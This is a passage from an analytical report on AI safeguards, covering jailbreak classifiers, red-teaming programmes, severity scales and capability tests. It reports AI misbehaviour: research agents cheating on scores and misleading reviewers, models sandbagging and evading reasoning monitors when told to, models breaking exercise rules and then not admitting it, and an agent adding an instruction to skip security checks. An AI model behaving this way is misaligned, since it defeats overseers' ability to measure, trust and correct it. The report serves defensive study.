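In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's activations. The model has already calculated these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For escalated exchanges, the system averages the scores of the probe and the second classifier, with slightly more weight on the probe. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they outperform either alone. The probe on its own flagged more harmless science questions than the external classifiers did.

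Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older system | Refusals in live traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
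| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The cost saving is very large, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests. That comparison sets 0.05% against the 0.38% of the 2025 study, which used different classifiers and a different sample. In the like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050% of requests. At 10 million requests a day, the final system would send about 550,000 to the second stage and refuse about 5,000.

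The evidence on robustness is weaker because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate, which is firmer evidence of an improvement. But the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the tests, so this comparison is only approximate.

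No attacker in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Defences that pass a fixed set of tests often fail against attackers who study the defences and adapt.

### Learning from a few observed attacks

If some attacks will always get through, a developer needs to learn as much as possible from each one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well this could work on models that newer ones have since overtaken, including GPT-4o. They took six known kinds of jailbreak, showed each defence a few successful examples, and then tested it on new attacks of the same kinds and on altered versions, to imitate an attacker who modifies a technique after a developer blocks it.

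All five defences relied on proliferation, in which a language model summarised how an observed jailbreak worked and then wrote imitations of it for other harmful requests. The model made 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack. The most effective defence retrained a classifier on these imitations and on harmless requests. Using one observed example of each kind of attack, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% for familiar attacks and by 93.6% for altered ones.

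Much of this came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the same classifier only on copies of the observed examples, about 12% of attacks in the combined tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations. Another defence used a language model to write text patterns for a simple filter to match. It also did well on familiar attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more on altered ones, as expected of a filter that looks for particular wording.

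Retraining also seems to have produced a better classifier instead of a stricter threshold. The researchers set the threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and refusals of harmless requests rose very little while successful attacks fell sharply. They caution that the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same public collection, which the original classifier had probably never seen. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect familiarity with the test material.

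The experiment starts once the developer has an example of the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that developers can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not in time to stop it. Their method can therefore shorten the time it takes to repair a guardrail, but not the time it takes to notice the problem. They leave open whether attackers who knew the method could design attacks around it, and warn against relying on it where a single answer could cause great harm.

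### Learning from users' reports

Users can supply examples too, but their reports are sparse and sometimes wrong. The right answer may also depend on where they work. For example, colleagues can usually share routine information but should not pass on a client's insurance details without a clear need. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to adapt a guardrail to such local norms without retraining it, by storing written rules for the guardrail to consult.

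A language model turns reported mistakes into general rules, such as one that allows people in confidential jobs to share public information. When similar cases have different correct answers, the system adds narrower rules that describe the difference.

The system waits for evidence before it applies a general rule, so that a single mistaken report does not become policy. It counts the cases that support the rule (s) and the cases that contradict it (c). If every level of accuracy was equally plausible at the start, these counts give a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution for the rule's true accuracy. The system uses the rule only if the 5th percentile of this distribution is at least 0.55, which means there is at least a 95% probability that the rule is right at least 55% of the time.

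When no cases contradict a rule, the 5th percentile equals 0.05 raised to the power 1/(s + 1), where s is the number of supporting cases. It is 0.22 after one supporting case, 0.549 after four and 0.607 after five, so the rule needs five supporting cases before it takes effect. If one case contradicts the rule, it needs about seven.

Kim and colleagues simulated up to ten days of use with 50 or 60 requests a day, drawn from two tests of privacy decisions and one of harmful agent behaviour. They scored each system from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both false positives and misses.

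| System | All reports correct | 10% of reports wrong | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules only, with no wait for evidence | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General rules account for most of the gain when reports are accurate, but the waiting rule matters more when some are wrong. Removing it lowered LiSA's score to 0.854 when 20% of reports were wrong.

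Live reports would probably be harder to learn from. Wrong reports in the simulation were random, but a group of real users who wanted a looser filter could submit matching false reports until a rule took effect. The simulated users also corrected every mistake, including misses, which real users rarely report. A live version might therefore learn mostly from complaints about false positives and become too permissive.

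### Repairs that cause new failures

Changing the model itself can have wider effects than changing a filter. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that keep updating themselves, cites evidence that even training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety. A developer could therefore undo an old repair while teaching a model something unrelated.

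Fixing one safety problem can also worsen another. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the example of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains pressure or a jailbreak. This helps if the model's usual response is good, but it can entrench a harmful tendency the model already has.

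Repairs may also fail to carry over to new settings. Before turning to classifiers, Sharma and colleagues trained a model directly against successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably extend from ordinary text to computer code. They recommend regression tests because a new classifier may perform better overall but be more vulnerable than the old one to one kind of attack.

Some faults persist through later updates. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an AI agent that rewrites another agent's instructions to improve its results. The researchers planted tasks that the second agent could complete only without checking a website's identity. The first agent then added a permanent instruction to skip this check. Later versions of the second agent inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further rounds of improvement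 on clean tasks. Another survey that Pu and colleagues cite found little evidence so far on how well repairs last in successor systems.

### Automated repair

If models keep improving faster, people may not be able to design and test repairs quickly enough. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work. They chose ten known failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct it by retraining a small open model.

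Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a description of it before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program scored the result. The agents then shared what they had learned and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and could not train the model on answers from a stronger model. The program disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

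For each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, which rewards balanced progress. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. A method that achieves nothing on one test scores zero overall.

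For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all persisted in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not generalise. A developer that measures a repair with a single benchmark may therefore improve little beyond the score on that benchmark.

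Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not test and refine their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The study does show that agents can search through methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for each researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

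A further experiment came closer to a developer's real situation. Claude Sonnet 5 agents had to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agents worked on all ten failures at once and rejected methods that made any of them significantly worse, caused more needless refusals, or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, they raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the agents were optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

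A monitor that read the agents' work and reasoning confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of the tests into their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating.

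All of this depends on having a test for the failure. When a problem is new or nobody has noticed it, agents have nothing to optimise. Wentworth had the same concern about correction by people. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and checking each attempted repair could take just as long. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure.

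### Judging research and trusting the researcher

When no test exists, someone has to judge which repair is worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models make this kind of judgement. They asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the judgements the researchers were highly confident in. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the preferred choice in 60% of the 92 resulting pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it may be only slightly better than guessing. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may prefer the wrong proposal.

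Training might improve this kind of judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a model that learned to choose between possible next steps in long tasks. Its advice raised another model's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. These were general tasks, and their recorded outcomes showed which choice had been better. Safety research often lacks such outcomes, especially when the aim is to prevent something that has not happened yet.

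Developers also need to know that an AI doing research is making an honest effort. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed instances of sabotage, though Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to engage. An open refusal delays the work, but staff can see it and reassign the task. Deliberately poor work is harder to catch because it can look like an honest failure.

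Reading a model's reasoning is one way to tell the difference, and Chen and colleagues' monitor relied partly on it. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade such monitors when testers told them to. The risk seemed largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so their monitor might miss much more cheating if an agent tried hard to hide it.

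## Adversarial testing by outside researchers and governments

Laboratory experiments can only measure how a guardrail handles attacks the researchers already have, so developers bring in outsiders to look for attacks their own staff have not thought of. They hire specialist firms and individual experts and run bug bounties. Anthropic and OpenAI also give access to government testers at AISI and CAISI. AISI is much the larger institute. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, it has £360 million in government funding, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

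### One cycle of testing

A red-teaming campaign starts with choosing testers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) explains that OpenAI's staff list their open questions about a model and the kinds of misuse they fear, then recruit people who know those subjects. For GPT-4, they prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they gave more weight to experience with misinformation and bias.

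The developer also decides which version of the model outside testers receive. An early version without guardrails gives them a first look at the model's underlying abilities, but it may not show everything the finished model can do, and the findings may be out of date by release. Testing the finished product shows what customers will get, but if that happens after launch, real attackers are looking for flaws at the same time.

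Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave government testers access to prototype classifiers before release, and to copies of the model with anything from no protection to the full set of safeguards. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected copy and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They could also compare a jailbroken answer with the unprotected model's answer to judge how harmful it was. Anthropic shared its safeguard designs, known weaknesses and the specific requests it prohibited, so that testers could focus their search. Testers also saw the classifiers' scores, which showed whether a failed attempt had come close to succeeding.

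An ordinary attacker has none of this help. Anthropic gives testers this access because it should let them find flaws sooner than criminals would. The time testers take to find a flaw is therefore not an estimate of how long a criminal would need.

Testers then write up each flaw so that someone else can reproduce it. OpenAI asks for the prompts and answers, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. Its staff check whether the behaviour breaks an existing rule, and if no rule covers it, they write one or change what they want the model to do. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature noticed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying. OpenAI added guardrails against this and a test that detects when the model departs from the approved voices.

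How a developer fixes a flaw depends partly on how serious it is. Anthropic could have individually blocked one universal jailbreak that government testers developed, but it restructured its safeguards because the underlying weakness would have allowed a class of similar attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cycle in which the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. Developers can automate much of this cycle. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 vary the red teamers' prompts and used a classifier to check the results.

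Automated tests are easy to repeat on every new model, but they mostly look for variations on known flaws. OpenAI reported that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against the kinds of attack tested, but a new kind could still work.

People who test a system repeatedly can find new kinds of flaws. Anthropic reports that continuing collaboration uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations did, because testers came to know the system well and, at critical times, talked to Anthropic's staff every day. The testers eventually built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which would have been difficult in a single short visit. Anthropic does not give the number of flaws found in each round, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from repetition and how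 much from the testers' unusually deep access.

Ahmad and colleagues note that this kind of testing is expensive, that it exposes testers to disturbing material, and that a record of working attacks is dangerous if it leaks. Testing also becomes harder as models improve. If a model gives expert-level answers about virology, only an expert in virology can tell whether a jailbroken answer is actually dangerous.

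### How long experts need

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak has to produce answers to forbidden requests that are roughly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the older system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a flaw that was already public. Breaking the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack. By the time of the report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

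Progress against jailbreaks was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI concluded that the main factor was how much work developers put into defences.

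AISI's figures for 2026 come from tests of individual models. The Decoder reported that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, according to the security company Penligent. Some took only hours to develop, though the testers had extensive information about the system.

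The 2025 figure of seven hours is for biology, which developers were defending most heavily, while the 2026 figure of six hours is for cybersecurity. AISI had found in 2025 that jailbreaking was much easier outside biology, so six hours may represent considerable progress, and the lower figure does not show that safeguards had stopped improving. A fair comparison would need equally skilled testers to attack both systems with the same access and the same list of forbidden tasks.

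### Tests of Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes an unusually large set of tests by outsiders. Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks, such as creating ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure to complete one would reflect the guardrails and not a lack of ability. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but did not expect perfect protection.

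| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then partial success on longer tasks |
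| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, and about five on another method | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns for each run | 5.4% success |

The public contest, which supplied most of the human effort, used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same second-stage classifier but its own first-stage probe. Contestants could not automate their attacks through a programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. They averaged about 100 attempts an hour, so many attempts were probably quick variations. The private contest targeted Fable 5 itself, but identity checks and a short schedule limited participation.

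Anthropic's automated attacker had fewer restrictions. It was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, and it could rewind a conversation after being blocked. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives its success rate as 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards. Because Anthropic used the same attacker for both, this is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger. The size of the improvement is less certain. Anthropic had trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red teamers, which may have prepared them better for this attacker than for an unfamiliar one. Most of the tasks were also simple, so 5.4% is a poor estimate of the success rate on a realistic cyberattack.

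How well Fable 5's launch safeguards held up depended on who tested them. One outside partner tried 30 published jailbreaks, and the model answered none of its harmful single-turn requests. Within a few hours, AISI's experts had a jailbreak that got the model to answer harmful single-turn requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of malicious work, but they could not reliably get it to finish long tasks. AISI was still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned against using these times to judge Fable 5's relative robustness, because it had been adapting its methods to long agent tasks during a compressed test.

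Tests without any attempt at evasion measure only whether the classifiers notice openly harmful work. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of a benchmark in which models try to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The flags came after 27 turns on average, so a block does not necessarily stop the work at the beginning.

### Why finding no jailbreak is weak evidence

If nobody in a contest finds a universal jailbreak, one may still exist, but it was hard for those contestants to find. Organizers can estimate how hard if they record the hours contestants spend. If testers need an average of m hours to find a universal jailbreak and have the same chance of success in every hour, the probability that they find none in t hours is exp(−t/m).

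| Average effort needed (m) | Chance that 50 hours find nothing | Chance that 1,000 hours find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 100 hours | 61% | Almost zero |
| 330 hours | 86% | 5% |
| 1,000 hours | 95% | 37% |
| 5,000 hours | 99% | 82% |

An unsuccessful 50-hour test could therefore miss a jailbreak that takes 100 hours to find. A thousand hours without success is much more informative, but a test that long still has a 5% chance of missing a jailbreak that takes 330 hours to find on average. Ten people as skilled as the testers, working full time, would put in 330 hours in less than a week. After release, a thousand people each trying for one hour a week would match the contest's total hours every week.

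The formula also treats all hours as equal, although AISI's experts achieved more in a few hours than most contestants did in the entire contest. The chance of success changes too, because people learn as they work. A thousand hours of short attempts by many people may reveal less than a few hundred hours of work by a small team that knows the system. Reports of adversarial tests are most useful when they include the testers' skill and access as well as the hours they spent.

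Testers can also measure the effort needed to jailbreak a model in money. The AI security nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of published techniques and 500 expert-guided ones (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost for those models above $14,200.

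That lower limit is too high if $14,200 was the total cost of the unsuccessful search. By the same calculation as for hours, the search would have had a 5% chance of failing even if a jailbreak cost about $4,700 on average. That is still 17 times the figure for Gemini, so the gap between companies is real. But a search through published techniques cannot show how well a model would resist new ones. AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round up to launch, although OpenAI may have fixed those before FAR.AI ran its tests. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum and does not consider a model secure just because it passes.

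Automated searches can also miss jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but AISI's testers still found some that OpenAI had to fix. A person can suggest a new idea that a large automated search may not reach because it keeps trying similar ones.

Hours of testing cannot prove that a system is safe, but the longer an attacker has to search for a jailbreak, the more chances account monitoring has to catch them. Authorised testers do not normally risk losing their accounts. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that safeguards are like speed bumps, which slow attackers but are unlikely to stop the most patient and best-resourced. The delay is valuable, but it may apply only to the person who finds the jailbreak. If they publish it, others can use it almost immediately, and the public's protection then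 depends on how quickly the developer responds.

### How to rate a jailbreak's severity

A developer with dozens of reports needs to know which to fix first, and a government needs to know which are emergencies. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 and, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), officials restricted access to the model. The following month, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies helping develop it.

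The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors add up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** over existing tools scores lower if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out the useful parts.
- **Breadth** across targets and kinds of attack scores zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponisation** scores higher the less work and skill with language models a real attack requires.
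- **Discoverability** scores highest if the technique is public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

Assessors can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no quick repair is possible. The ban on lowering it prevents a company from calculating a high score and then arguing for a lower level.

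Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows why the assessment starts with capability gain. Scanners now detect Log4Shell, so a jailbroken model that finds the flaw today provides zero capability gain, although it does the same thing it would have done in 2021. The assessment therefore stops at CJS-0, even if the jailbreak technique is public and easy to use.

This rule keeps developers from treating every bypass as an emergency. It also means a rating needs a date and a record of the tools assessors used for comparison, because an old CJS-3 finding may no longer be urgent and a rating based on an incomplete comparison may be too low.

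Assessors have considerable discretion when they compare a jailbreak with other tools. A company cannot lower the final level, but it can end the assessment at the start by deciding that the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools. Outsiders can check that decision only if they can repeat the comparison. The existing tools can include other AI models, and FAR.AI's results suggest that an attacker could jailbreak some of them for under $300. If assessors count anything those jailbroken models will do as already available, weak guardrails at one company will make failures at every other company look less serious.

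The scale could also undervalue speed. A model that finds only well-known flaws may still be dangerous if it can search thousands of neglected systems overnight. The draft gives its highest capability score to jailbreaks that significantly accelerate experts, so assessors could count this speed as a gain. To do so, they would need to compare the time and cost of an attack as well as check whether existing tools could perform it.

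### Reports from people without a contract

Many people who discover flaws are not part of any testing programme. They may be academics, security professionals or customers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies are far behind the software industry in dealing with such people, and it makes three proposals. The first is a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers, so that companies can reproduce and rank reports more easily. The second is for developers to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers legally. The third is a shared system for sending a report to everyone it affects, since a jailbreak for one company's model often works on another's.

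Legal protection matters because testing a guardrail can look like attacking it. A researcher who bypasses a filter may be breaking the company's terms of use, and could lose her account or face a lawsuit for reporting what she found. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Without one, careful researchers have more reason to stay away than criminals, who don't intend to identify themselves.

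A criminal whose account is suspended can claim to be a researcher. Rules that require testers to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, leave other people's data alone and report promptly help the company tell the two apart by their conduct. A company's safe harbour also cannot guarantee that prosecutors or other companies will take no action. For the most dangerous biological information, a developer might reasonably allow only vetted people to run tests, since even a well-meaning tester could end up with instructions that nobody should have.

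Developers have so far opened their programmes gradually. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased classifier system that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers needed an invitation, which the company said allowed it to respond to submissions promptly. Later that month, it also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or other public sites. This is useful because people can report a jailbreak without testing it. In July 2026, Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

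These programmes are narrower than what Longpre and colleagues propose. They concentrate on bypasses that could help someone cause serious harm, while a broader programme would also accept reports of privacy leaks, discrimination and other faults. A narrow scope lets a small team prioritise the most dangerous reports, but people who find other problems have no clear way to report them.

Coordination between companies is harder still. If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on four models and tells only one developer, the other three remain exposed. If the researcher tells all four, more people know how to use the jailbreak before everyone has fixed it. Software companies manage a similar risk by agreeing to keep flaws secret while they prepare repairs. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far such practices could transfer to AI safeguards.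 A software patch usually closes a specific hole, but a retrained classifier may stop the reported prompts and still miss a reworded version. A shared disclosure system would therefore need to have the original researcher test the repair, as the government institutes do. It would also have to include models with public weights, whose developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

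## Capability tests and the choice of safeguards under uncertainty

The harm a jailbreak can cause depends on the model's capabilities, so developers also test what a model could do without guardrails. The results help them decide how strong its guardrails need to be.

### How a capability test works

A developer first works out what currently stops people from causing the harm. OpenAI thinks a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a beginner who wants to make a known biological weapon. Four of its tests for GPT-6 Astra therefore measure practical laboratory knowledge, such as how to find out why an experiment failed.

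The largest of these has 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks all the true statements and no others. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the threshold for this test at 31%, a score that only about a fifth of the experts exceeded. It also based the thresholds for the other three tests on experts' answers.

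| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The table includes the last column because models refuse some of these questions, which lowers their scores even when they know the answers. On the test of hands-on knowledge, the 80% threshold lies between Astra's two scores, so the test does not show whether the model reached it. OpenAI assumed that it had, which put Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests. The company applied the safeguards for High biological capability, the level below Critical.

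Even a perfect score would show only that a model answers questions well. Researchers need a trial with people to find out whether it helps a beginner in a real laboratory, and OpenAI accepts that such trials could still change its conclusion.

Cybersecurity tests come closer to the real activity because the model can do the work on a computer. In ExploitBench, the model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It receives the source code, a description of each flaw, the patch that fixed it and ordinary debugging tools. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for making the software run code the model chooses.

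### Why scores can be too low

A test can reveal only the abilities that testers manage to draw out, a process called elicitation. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability. In a setup that allowed up to 64 helper agents, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a well-defended browser, so a one-hour test would have recorded a failure.

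A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, though the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These experiments measure what Astra can do when instructed, not how often it would sandbag on its own. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch sandbagging reliably.

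In Apollo Research's tests for deception, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A low score on a capability test is similarly hard to interpret if the model may have recognised the test.

### Why scores can be too high

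A model can score well on a test because its training data included the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

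Designers can also give answers away by accident. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, a setting in the test software contained the phrase "single_true", and some early versions of the company's models inferred from it that each question had a single correct answer. OpenAI has since retired the test.

Models sometimes cheat as well. AISI gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking exercises to find a hidden piece of text, with 475 runs for each model. All five tried to break the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched for solutions online, and some attacked systems outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked afterwards, the models identified their conduct as wrong less than half the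 time.

Counting these runs as successes makes a score too high, but discarding them can make it too low, because a model that breaks into the testing system has shown real hacking ability, even if it isn't the kind the testers wanted to measure.

Test targets may also be easier than real ones. The security company Irregular tests models on current software and devices, without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model used a common browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

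A test becomes less informative as models approach the maximum score. Once every new model passes, the test cannot distinguish a model that is slightly better at hacking from one that is far more dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on one kind of hacking exercise between August and November 2025. By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, it had retired its own set of these exercises.

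### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

When test results are uncertain, a developer can wait for proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold before strengthening its safeguards, or strengthen them unless it can rule that out. Anthropic took the second, more cautious approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

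Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model required them. Anthropic's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. The protections included classifiers to detect biological weapons content and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that they were unnecessary.

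Anthropic had decided to do this before it knew how Opus 4 would perform. The previous model was still well below the threshold, but progress suggested that a later model would soon come close, and the company expected its first version of the safeguards to need debugging. Preparing early gave it time to practise on a model that might not need them.

No test is perfect, so the same reasoning could apply to every model, but Anthropic applied it only where it saw a marked jump in ability. It released Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved more modestly, under the older, weaker ASL-2 protections. It also ruled out needing the stricter ASL-4 protections for Opus 4. The rule therefore still depends on someone judging how much evidence is enough to rule out a danger.

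### GPT-6 Astra from the first warning to release

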